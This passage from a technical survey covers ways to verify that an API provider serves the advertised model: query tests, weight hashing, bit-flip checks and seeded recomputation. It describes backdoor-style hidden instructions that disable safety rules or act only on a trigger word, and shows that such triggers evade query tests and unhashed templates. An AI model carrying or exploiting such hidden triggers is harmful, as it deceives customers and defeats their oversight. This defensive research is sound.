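| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
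| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

RUT did no better than chance against the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, which the inverse-square rule helps to explain. Eight bits allow 256 values where four bits allow 16, so rounding errors are about one-sixteenth as large. If the answers shift in proportion, detecting an 8-bit copy takes 16 squared, or 256, times as many queries as detecting a 4-bit one (25,600 instead of 100). The real ratio may be far from 256, because quantization software treats unusually large weights differently at each precision. Zhu and colleagues also derive an inverse-square law for RUT, assuming that token probabilities follow a power law.

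The choice of prompts greatly affected RUT's score. For the 4-bit copy of Gemma, the score was 39% with ordinary conversations, 30% with mathematics problems and 14% with programming tasks. For the 8-bit copy of Llama, mathematics problems worked best, at 25% compared with 13% for conversations. A customer worried about a particular change could try several kinds of prompt on a local copy with that change before paying for any queries.

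Hardware alone caused some false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues moved the unchanged models to another type of GPU, RUT flagged them in 6% to 9% of checks and MET in 8% to 14%, although the target false-alarm rate for both tests was 5%.

### Allowing for a provider's settings

A provider can also alter a model's answers without changing the weights, by choosing another temperature, penalizing repeated words or adding a default instruction. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as honest choices and looks for the few answers that remain surprising after allowing for them.

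The customer sends 200 prompts once each and runs the answers through a local copy of the reference model to compute each token's surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. If an answer's expected total surprisal is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 36, the answer's score is (36 − 20) / 4 = 4.

A higher temperature raises the scores of the whole batch, so the program tries 151 temperatures and keeps the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the reference model with 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and chose a number that each combination exceeded at most 5% of the time. The limits were between five and eight answers out of 200.

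The tests used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which have 27 and 31 billion weights. The table gives the detection rate when the provider replaced a tenth of the answers with another model's. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones at most 400.

| Advertised model | Model answering 10% of queries | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
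| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Each check cost 0.7 to 15.5 cents in queries and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Doubling the queries to 400 raised the two rates in the first row to 62% and 93%. But more queries didn't help on long answers from the developer's own service. Detection there never exceeded 7%, even when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. The same model was much easier to detect when it came from the other provider, so the substitute's settings can matter as much as its weights.

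Among 26 services that appeared to be honest, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%, and most rates were below 1%. These rates depended on which settings counted as honest. When those settings did not include repetition and presence penalties, the check flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time on short answers.

Mei and colleagues also adapted RUT and MET to allow for the same honest settings. With 200 queries and a tenth of the answers replaced, neither detected anything. RUT reacts to a change in temperature, which Zhu and colleagues consider an advantage. But if the customer has to accept many temperatures, the alarm threshold must be higher than the shifts they cause, so RUT misses smaller shifts from a changed model.

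*API-TAIL* treats quantized versions of the reference model as honest, so it is unsuitable for a customer who is paying for full precision. On short answers, it flagged services with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of checks.

### Random numbers and single words

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. *One Token Is Enough* uses such preferences to verify a model from single-token answers. It asks for random numbers, colours, animals and similar items in four languages, poses each question 15 times, and compares the answer frequencies with those from a trusted service.

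The paper reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms are as common as misses. It was 23.3% with one question and 15 queries, and fell to 10.6% with 120 queries, 9.5% with 240 and 7.3% with 600. Going from 120 to 600 queries removed less than a third of the errors, which suggests that some models have very similar preferences. A check of 240 queries costs at most a few cents. The misses come from comparisons between different models, so the 7.3% doesn't measure how often the method would miss an 8-bit copy of the same model.

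*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applies a similar idea to random strings of digits or bits. Its method, IRIS, trains a classifier on strings from the advertised model and possible substitutes, then averages the evidence from independent queries. To decide how many queries to send, it first measures how quickly errors fall as the number of queries rises from one to four. On six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the errors fell roughly exponentially. In a test with eight queries, MET ranked a substituted model as more suspicious than an honest one 99% of the time, compared with 73% for RUT.

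Detection takes more queries when the substitute model writes only some of the answers. If 70% of a substitute's answers reveal it but it writes only a tenth of them, the chance of detection per query falls to 7%. The formula for independent samples then gives 42 queries for a 5% miss rate, or 85 if the substitute writes a twentieth of the answers. Measured query counts also roughly doubled each time the substitute's share halved. For typical pairs of commercial models, IRIS needed about 8 queries when the substitute wrote 40% of the answers, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%.

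This favourable pattern requires answers that the honest model almost never gives. Otherwise, the inverse-square rule applies, and halving the share of replaced answers quadruples the number of queries needed. The numbers above measure how well IRIS ranks services, not how often it raises a correct alarm at a fixed threshold. When 30% of the answers were replaced, a stricter test using 80 queries detected the change 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. That detection rate excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart.

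*DistDNA*, by Hu and colleagues, identifies a model by collecting four answers to each of 20 prompts and finding the most similar of 115 known models. It was correct 81% of the time by direct comparison and 90% with a trained classifier. The customer needs 640 answers from each known model in advance. Because the method always picks the nearest known model, it would probably identify a lightly modified copy as the original, so it is more useful for identifying a substitute than for detecting tampering.

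### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues designed KBF for a customer who suspects a reseller of serving a different model and can also query the official service. It works without access to the model's weights. The official model proposes questions about obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. KBF keeps a question only if the official model gives the same answer three times. Usually, a small model must also give a different answer. The official model's answers don't have to be correct, because KBF tests only whether the reseller's model repeats them.

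In tests with 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions by a model of the same or a lower price class, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. In 30 checks of unchanged models with different role instructions, temperatures and added documents, KBF raised no alarms, while MET raised 29 and IRIS six. MET was detecting real changes in the answers, so its alarms are false if the customer wants to verify only the model, but not if the customer also wants to verify its instructions, temperature and documents.

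KBF used between 105 and 681 questions per model, sent in groups of ten. Checking Claude Opus 4.6 with 681 questions cost 24 cents, and checking GPT-6 Astra with 538 cost 67 cents. In a separate run, generating the questions for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2.06. All 16 models still matched their recorded answers after seven weeks, but two no longer did after nine. Checking Claude Opus 4.6 daily for a year would cost about $88, and generating new questions every two months would add about $12.

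KBF flagged none of nine services that used 8-bit or 4-bit weights, because its threshold tolerates small increases in contradictory answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted its own recorded answers on 1.3% of 224 questions. KBF allows for the uncertainty in that figure, so a service fails only if it contradicts about 16 or more of the recorded answers, or 7%. A quantized copy that contradicted 5% of them would pass.

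A more sensitive test, which checks whether individual answers changed, distinguished four of the nine services from the reference. The evidence of a difference was strong for two of them, which used 4-bit weights. One of the other two results had a 3.5% probability of arising by chance, which is weak evidence after nine tests.

The table summarizes what each method needs.

| Method | Needed for comparison | Queries per check | Length of each answer | Models tested |
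|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET | Answers from the reference model | 100 to 250 | Up to 50 tokens | Open and commercial |
| RUT | Reference weights | 100 | Up to 30 tokens | 2 to 11 billion weights |
| *API-TAIL* | Reference weights | 200 | Up to 30 or 400 tokens | 27 and 31 billion weights |
| *One Token Is Enough* | Answers from a trusted service | 120 to 600 | One token | 165 served models |
| IRIS | Answers from the reference and likely substitutes | 8 to 80 | A short string | 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and commercial |
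| *DistDNA* | Answers from every candidate | 80 | A normal answer | 115 open models |
| KBF | Answers from the official service | About 11 to 70 | Ten short answers | 29 commercial models |

### Model size and the size of the change

None of these experiments shows that larger models need more queries. RUT's scores for 4-bit copies fall from 64% to 59% to 39% as the models grow from three to seven to nine billion weights. Larger models often tolerate quantization better, which would make their quantized copies harder to detect. But the three models come from different companies, so the trend could be a coincidence. *API-TAIL* detected substitutes for the 31-billion-weight model more easily than most substitutes for the 27-billion-weight one.

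The similarity of the two models matters much more than their size. With 200 short-answer queries to Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from 33% for the previous release to 100% for an unrelated model. KBF found larger models slightly easier to check because they know more obscure facts. When Fang and colleagues tested substitution by more expensive models, all 13 missed substitutions involved references with at most 115 questions.

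Larger models need more computation for each query and for running a local copy. RUT's 300,000 local tokens would take at least seven minutes of GPU time for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 55 seconds for one with nine billion. Both times are far shorter than the days needed for a pool of optimized prompts, but the customer still has to hold the weights in memory.

### Why optimized prompts detect eight-bit copies

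In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues concluded that checks based only on output are unreliable for detecting subtle substitutions, and suggested relying on trusted hardware instead. According to Zhu and colleagues, Cai's team found that fingerprinting methods missed quantized models. Yet five *ESF* samples detected at least 99.2% of changes, including 8-bit quantization.

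*ESF* assumes that the provider replaces the model for every query, while RUT's scores average over partial replacement. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because a test that reliably detected full replacement would average well above 4.9%.

Access to the weights does not explain the difference in query counts either, since RUT and *ESF* both require a local copy. But RUT uses the copy only to judge answers, while *ESF* also uses it to choose prompts. This choice of prompts is probably the main reason for the difference, because under the inverse-square rule, a prompt that shifts the answers ten times as far reduces the number of queries a hundredfold. RUT's scores also vary with the kind of prompt, even without any optimization, which supports this explanation.

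A check's sensitivity also depends on its threshold. *ESF* can use a strict threshold because it assumes a known sampling limit. *API-TAIL* shows how much sensitivity a check can lose when it has to accept many settings. If an *ESF* check accepted 8-bit copies as honest, it would no longer detect them.

Zhu and colleagues' sampling temperature of 0.5 may also contribute, because it makes unlikely tokens rarer and those tokens can provide much of the evidence of a change. When Mei and colleagues scored long Qwen answers using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, detection fell from 69% to 8%.

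Cai and colleagues' warning therefore applies to ordinary prompts and unknown settings, but not to a customer who holds the weights and knows how the provider samples. Even that customer needs more queries if the provider uses the changed model for only some of them. If the 8-bit copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, which one *ESF* sample detected 43.4% of the time, answered only a tenth of the queries, the detection rate would fall to 4.3% per query. The customer would then need about 104 queries instead of nine to have a 1% chance of missing the copy. Ordinary prompts would probably require far more.

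### Changed instructions around an unchanged model

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* tested whether grading a system's answers reveals changes to the software around the model. It changed one component at a time and graded the answers with fixed rules and with GPT-5-nano, a small commercial language model. The table gives the percentage of answers each grader accepted.

| System | Fixed rules | GPT-5-nano |
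|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| Instructions changed | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Tools changed | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Retrieved documents changed | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Supporting software changed | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| Answers edited afterwards | 61.9 | 77.4 |

Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the unchanged system and 52.6% of those from the system with changed instructions.

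Comparing answers with a reference model's can work much better than grading them, because it can detect a good answer that the reference model would have been unlikely to write. When Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions that told Mistral and Gemma to ignore their safety rules, RUT's average score was between 86% and 90%. One Qwen service openly adds its own instructions, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of checks with short answers and 99% of checks with long ones.

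Neither approach works if the instructions take effect only when a particular word appears. On ordinary test questions, a system with such an instruction made the same decisions as the unchanged system every time. When the questions contained the word, 81% of its answers were harmful, compared with 48% for a version built on Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for one built on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* also proves a limit on all such tests. If a change shifts the distribution of answers by an average of *ε*, then *N* queries can raise the chance of an alarm by at most *Nε* above the false alarm rate. Suppose the trigger word appears in one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A check with 200 queries can then raise the chance of an alarm by at most two percentage points, and the customer would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of sending the word at least once. If the customer's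 prompts never contain the word, *ε* is zero and no number of queries can reveal the change.

Comparing hashes of the instructions and other components would reveal the change without any queries, but only if the changed component is among those hashed. In another test, the harmful instruction was in the template that formats the conversation, which was not hashed. Every hash matched, even though 86% of the answers to questions with the trigger word were harmful.

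## The cost of checking the weights directly

Anyone who can read the model file can compare the weights directly instead of querying the model. This detects even changes too small to alter any answer. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, so the customer can store the digest instead of a second copy of the model.

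### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, splits the file into blocks of 64 bytes. It mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, mixes the result with the second block, and continues to the end of the file. Every block takes the same amount of work, so hashing time is proportional to file size.

Hashing never runs the network, so the size of the network's inputs has little effect on the computation hashing needs. Increasing the image size from 224 × 224 to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels multiplies ViT-L-32's own computation by 138 but enlarges its file by only about 1%. The file grows because a vision transformer stores some numbers for each patch position. For a language model, the length of prompts and answers has no effect on hashing.

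A digest is useful only if the customer knows that it came from the right source. The developer can show this by signing the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that signing a record took 9 milliseconds when it held one digest for a whole model, and 38 milliseconds when it held a separate digest for each of ResNet152's 932 layers. Signing therefore adds almost nothing to the hashing time.

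The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes its use in the model libraries of NVIDIA and Kaggle. The software hashes each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the file names and hashes. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

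SHA-256 has to process its blocks in order, so several processors cannot share the work. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, allows them to share it. The computer hashes each block separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains at the root. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, a 16-gigabyte model has about 1.95 million blocks and needs 21 rounds of pairing. An owner who edits one block can update the root with 22 hashes. A check for tampering has to hash every block again, because the changed block could be anywhere in the file.

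### Measured hashing times

PyPI's *Model Signing*, the download page for the OpenSSF software, gives times for Falcon-7B, a language model that takes up 14 gigabytes.

| Computer | Hashing method | Signing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 virtual cores, 200 GB of memory | Standard | 12.2 s | 11.8 s |
| 48 virtual cores, 200 GB of memory | 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |
| 2 virtual cores, 4 GB of memory | Standard | 2 min | 2 min |
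| 2 virtual cores, 4 GB of memory | 1 GB pieces in parallel | 2 min | 2 min |

Verifying an 8-kilobyte file on the larger computer took 0.6 seconds, which is the fixed time for everything except hashing. Subtracting this from the total times gives a hashing speed of about 1.25 gigabytes a second with the standard method and 12 with parallel hashing. The developers ran each test only once, so the shortest times are rough.

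The smaller computer hashed only 0.12 gigabytes a second, and parallel hashing didn't help, probably because its disk was the limit. With 4 gigabytes of memory, it had to read most of the 14-gigabyte file from disk, while the larger computer may already have had the whole file in memory.

GPUs can hash weights much faster than ordinary processors. Gan and Ghodsi tested GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion weights. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Using a hash tree on a GPU was up to 269 times faster. If both figures refer to the same hash function, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, hashing around 90 gigabytes a second. For SHA-256, the GPU was only about 50 times faster, because modern processors have special instructions for that function.

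The method also affects memory use. PyTorch, the software that loaded the models, stores a network's layers in separate parts of GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing took another 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL, as much as the model itself. Hashing the layers in place took 54 megabytes.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) suggests that a GPU could verify a terabyte in seconds, because the fastest cards read up to 3 terabytes of memory a second. This is probably too optimistic for a single card, because hashing can be slower than reading memory. The GPU in the *Sentry* tests can read 768 gigabytes a second but hashed at about an eighth of that speed.

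Their estimates for ordinary processors are inconsistent. They expect a 100-gigabyte model to take several minutes, but also expect 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each to take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. The second estimate is closer to the speed measured for Falcon-7B, at which 100 gigabytes would take 80 seconds.

### From 300 million weights to a trillion

If the computer reads and hashes at the same time, the slower of the two processes determines how long a check takes:

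*time = file size / min(D, c × h)*

Here *D* is the disk's reading speed, *c* is the number of processor cores and *h* is the hashing speed of one core. The table assumes that one core hashes 1.25 gigabytes a second, so four cores can hash data as quickly as the fast disk reads it, at 5 gigabytes a second. The slow disk reads 0.12 gigabytes a second.

| Model | Bytes per weight | File size | One core, fast disk | Four cores, fast disk | Slow disk |
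|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-32 | 4 | 1.2 GB | 1 s | 0.2 s | 10 s |
| 8 billion weights | 2 | 16 GB | 13 s | 3 s | 2.2 min |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 | 2 TB | 27 min | 6.7 min | 4.6 hours |

Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, is a trillion-parameter model like the one in the last row. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the times.

With a fast disk and four cores, an hourly check of even the trillion-weight model would keep the disk busy only 11% of the time. A provider would have to spread such a large model over several servers, which can share the work. If three servers each hash a third of the file, the check takes just over two minutes. If the weights are already in the memory of 24 GPUs and each GPU hashes 90 gigabytes a second, it takes about one second.

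One core can therefore hash a model with eight billion weights in far less than the five minutes two GPUs needed to make one *ESF* prompt. Comparing digests detects every change to the file.

### Flipped bits in a running model

A hash of the file on disk can't detect changes to the model after it is loaded into memory. Radiation and electrical faults occasionally flip bits in memory, and an attacker can flip them on purpose with Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly reads rows of memory until cells in neighbouring rows leak charge. According to *SBFA* (2025), one well-chosen flip is enough to reduce a large language model's answers to near-random guesses.

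Early defences protected image classifiers and networks on small devices. DeepAttest (2019) hid a device-specific mark in the weights and read it back inside protected hardware. RADAR (2021) added up small groups of weights whenever the processor loaded them and kept two bits of each sum as a checksum.

The method relies on how computers store 8-bit weights, which range from −128 to 127. Flipping a weight's top bit changes its value by 128. Suppose a group contains the weights 5, −3, 20 and 10, which add up to 32. Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns 5 into −123 and the sum into −96. Dividing the sum by 128 and rounding down gives 0 before the flip and −1 after it. One bit of the checksum records whether this result is even or odd, so the flip changes that bit.

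Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out. To make this hard to exploit, *RADAR* uses a secret key to choose which weights to add and which to subtract, and builds each group from weights that lie far apart. The table compares *RADAR* with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard checksum for detecting errors in stored data. The times come from a simulated eight-core processor.

| Network | Weights | Group size | *RADAR*: added time | *RADAR*: storage | CRC: added time | CRC: storage |
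|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8 | 5.3% | 8.2 KB | 27% | 28.7 KB |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 512 | 1.8% | 5.6 KB | 9.7% | 36.4 KB |

*RADAR* detected about 95% of the bit flips in an attack that cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 70% to 0.2%. It is less reliable at detecting flips in lower bits, but an attacker needs about three times as many of these flips to do the same damage.

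The checksums have to be in memory that the attacker can't reach, and *RADAR* puts them on the processor chip. With groups of 512 weights, a model with eight billion weights would need 3.9 megabytes. One with a trillion would need 490 megabytes, which is far more than a chip normally has to spare. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) saves time and storage by hashing only the layers most vulnerable to flipped bits, but this leaves the other layers unchecked.

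### Run-time checks on language models

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own computation as the checksum. The server runs a fixed test prompt and compares the last layer's output numbers, before the model picks a token, with a stored reference. Almost any flipped bit in a weight that the prompt uses will change these numbers slightly. The reference is smaller than a kilobyte, so it is presumably a digest of the numbers, because the full list for a LLaMA 3 model would take about 250 kilobytes.

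Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models, on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They also measured how much time the check adds when the server runs it after every answer of up to 200 tokens. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate and the added time.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | 10-token test | 200-token test | 1,000-token test |
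|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 1 billion | 32 | 84.4% / 0.8% | 96.6% / 7.7% | 98.9% / 28.9% |
| Phi 4 mini | 3.5 billion | 8 | 96.7% / 0.6% | 99.8% / 1.4% | 99.9% / 4.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 8 billion | 16 | 69.1% / 0.6% | 93.6% / 4.0% | 98.1% / 17.0% |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 16 | 67.0% / 0.6% | 91.1% / 1.0% | 97.7% / 3.5% |
| QwQ | 30 billion | 8 | 72.3% / 0.5% | 95.7% / 2.8% | 97.5% / 9.2% |

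As a percentage, the added time does not rise with model size, because a larger model also takes longer to write the answer. To write 200 tokens, the GPU has to read all the weights about 200 times. It can process a short test prompt in a single reading, so the check should add at least 0.5% to the time. With a test prompt of one token, the measured increase was 0.3% to 0.7%. Longer prompts add more because the arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the weights.

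The abstract reports a detection rate above 94%, but with 200 tokens the method reached that rate on only five of the ten models. The missed flips are probably harmless, since most were in the lowest bits of a weight and they had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. The method detected all the tested attacks that disable a model's refusals by flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits.

The server doesn't need to run the check after every answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite an attack on GPU memory that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one useful bit flip. If the 200-token test takes 4% as long as a typical answer, running it every few minutes adds almost no computing time.

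Because the comparison is exact, a difference in rounding could cause a false alarm. GPUs can round differently when the software changes or when they process the test prompt together with other queries, so the operator would have to run the test under fixed conditions and record a new reference after each software update. A single short prompt would also leave some experts of a mixture-of-experts model unchecked.

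*LM-Fix* can also repair the damage. It stores extra data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, uses it to find the affected rows and columns of a layer, and solves a set of equations for the original values. This was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) also locates flipped bits. It can find the layer and the bit if it has a clean copy of the model, but otherwise it can identify only the block of layers.

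*AttestLLM* (2025), designed for language models on phones and similar devices, spreads the work over time by checking a few random layers after every *f* tokens. If an attacker has altered *t* of a model's *M* layers and each round checks *k* of them, the chance of missing the attack in *r* rounds is

*P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 32 layers, one of them altered, and four checked per round, each round misses the attack with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. It takes 35 rounds to bring the chance below 1%. If a round takes place every 100 tokens, that is 3,500 tokens. Checking the layers in a fixed order would cover all of them in eight rounds, but an attacker who knew the order could restore each layer just before its turn.

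### Comparing internal values instead of weights

Some methods read a model's weights or internal values but are designed to tolerate changes. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is meant to establish whether one language model descends from another, even after heavy fine-tuning or pruning. The method runs the same texts through both models and records the internal values at one layer. For each model, it then uses those values to make a table of how similar each pair of texts is.

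The score compares the two tables. If *A* and *B* are the tables after subtracting the row and column averages, it is

*similarity = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)*

The score is 1 when the tables have the same pattern and near 0 when they have nothing in common. It compares relations between texts, so it works for models of different widths and does not change when the internal values are reordered.

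In tests with Llama-2-7B, the score at the 18th layer averaged 0.997 for models derived from it and 0.222 for unrelated models. The derived models included a 4-bit copy, which an integrity check should flag. A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, because the score doesn't measure how much a model has changed. A version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens scored 0.9950, while one fine-tuned on 700 billion scored 0.9962.

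*REEF* needs no training or gradients, and its scores settle after 200 to 300 texts. For a model with seven billion weights and 300 texts of 50 tokens each, the forward passes should take about two seconds per model at 100 trillion operations a second. Stopping at the 18th of 32 layers would cut that time by almost half. Comparing the tables adds negligible computation. The check is faster than hashing the file on one core, but its time grows with the length of the texts as well as the size of the model. The verifier also needs a GPU that can hold the weights.

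### The hashed file and the served model

A hash doesn't protect against a provider that reports the right digest but serves a different model. The provider can even delete the approved file once it has recorded the digest.

A hash tree can at least establish that the provider still has the file. The customer, who keeps only the root, asks for blocks chosen at random, and the provider returns each one with the 21 digests needed to recompute the root. If the provider has lost or changed 1% of the blocks, 459 requests will reveal it 99% of the time. For a 16-gigabyte model, those requests transfer about 4 megabytes of data. But a provider can pass this check while serving a 4-bit copy, because keeping the unused 16-gigabyte file on disk costs very little compared with the GPU memory the copy saves.

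Even an honest provider can hash the right file and then run altered weights. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker can change the weights after the processor checks them and before the GPU uses them. Hashing the weights in GPU memory closes most of this gap. A remote customer still has to trust whoever reports the result, unless it comes from protected hardware that can attest to it. This attestation took about 1.2 seconds in tests of *EnclaveX* (2026).

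### Quantized copies

Exact checks can also be too strict. An 8-bit version of a model will have a different digest from the original, even if the customer agreed to that version and the provider made it carefully. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not by how much or why.

One solution is to quantize the approved weights again with the same settings and compare the results. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) did this for five files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer. For four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, all 434 tables of weights matched the rebuilt ones exactly. The files would still have had different digests, because they also contain names, licence details and default settings. Hashing each table of weights separately is therefore better.

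The fifth file, a version of Phi-3.5-mini, matched only after Patodiya changed how the software stored 32 of its 197 tables, because newer software used a different format for them. To check a quantized model this way, a customer must know the exact recipe and repeat the work for every version the provider offers.

### Files that match but don't work

Patodiya rebuilt those five files because they were useless. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files for models that can write code and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming problems, including six that solved none. One responded to a request for a simple function with a fluent introduction and a description of the function, but no code.

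The five rebuilt files matched the published ones, so nobody had corrupted them, and the fault was in the quantization. Patodiya quantized the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B again with an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on sample text, so that the software could round those weights more carefully. The number of problems solved rose from zero to between 106 and 113. The settings alone don't explain the failures, because the same settings, also without the matrix, produced working versions of a smaller model in the same family.

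The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) separates three kinds of claim a signature can support: that a file is unchanged, that someone made it by a certain process, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. A matching digest supports only the first. Rebuilding the file supports the second, and the third requires running the model.

A basic test of whether a file works is quick. Patodiya's first screen, a set of 15 easy programming problems, took 12 to 105 seconds per file on a gaming GPU, with a median of 30 seconds. Hashing a 1.7-gigabyte file, the size of one of the broken versions, takes about 1.4 seconds on one core. In a follow-up test of 66 files that had passed the screen, none was useless, although some may still have been worse than the original model.

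The result also depends on settings outside the weights. Two community versions of another coding model came without the template that formats the user's question, so Ollama used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the correct template and the same weights, they solved 98 and 101.

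## The cost of checks that the provider helps to run

A matching hash is weak evidence about any particular answer, but a cooperating provider can send better evidence with its answers. The customer can then recompute some of the answers, check a mathematical proof, or rely on hardware that signs a record of the software it loaded. These approaches divide the computation very differently between provider and customer.

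### Repeating the provider's random choices

Tests of output text need many queries mainly because language models pick tokens at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this randomness by giving the provider and the verifier the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to every token's raw score and taking the highest total. In the Token-DiFR method, the provider does this as usual and returns only the text. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the reference model, adds the same random numbers and finds the token it would have chosen at each position. Suppose the highest totals are 12.3 for "cat" and 12.1 for "dog". If the provider returned "dog", the gap is 0.2, which rounding could explain. If it returned a token with a total of 7.0, the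 gap is 5.3, which rounding could hardly explain. The verifier caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

Honest providers returned the verifier's token more than 98% of the time. Slightly altered models often did so more than 95% of the time, so the test needs many tokens to tell them apart. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect test, and counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%. For 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens in the best case. A provider can also save memory by compressing the cache, which holds values from earlier tokens that the model reuses when it writes the next one. Detecting a cache compressed to 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

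The threshold depends on which runs count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues set it using runs of the unchanged model on different GPUs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, one honest serving program differed from the others about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so they excluded that program. Even then, the standard score could not reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on this model, though a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software.

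Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, who only has to accept seeds from customers and disclose how the service samples tokens. Without seeds, a customer can still test at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could use the approved model only for those requests.

### Recording internal values

A matching token gives no direct evidence about the computation that produced it, but the model's internal values differ slightly even when the token is the same. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest values in the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding mainly affects small values, which often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling.

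Storing each of the 128 values with its position would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if positions 3 and 5 have the values 10 and 14, both points lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 4. The provider stores only the 2 and the 4, and a verifier who enters position 3 gets 10 back. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for the arithmetic, the record for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, or about eight per token. Storing all the last-layer values of Llama 3.1 8B for the same tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

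The verifier recomputes the values and compares them with the record. Computers store these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs with different GPUs and attention programs, compared with at least 125 when another model had produced the answer.

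Hidden instructions, including a short one to always praise tacos, changed at least 67 exponents. TOPLOC can therefore detect some changes to a model's instructions as well as changes to its weights. It is less reliable at detecting lower-precision computation. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, and suggest that telling them apart may require identical hardware.

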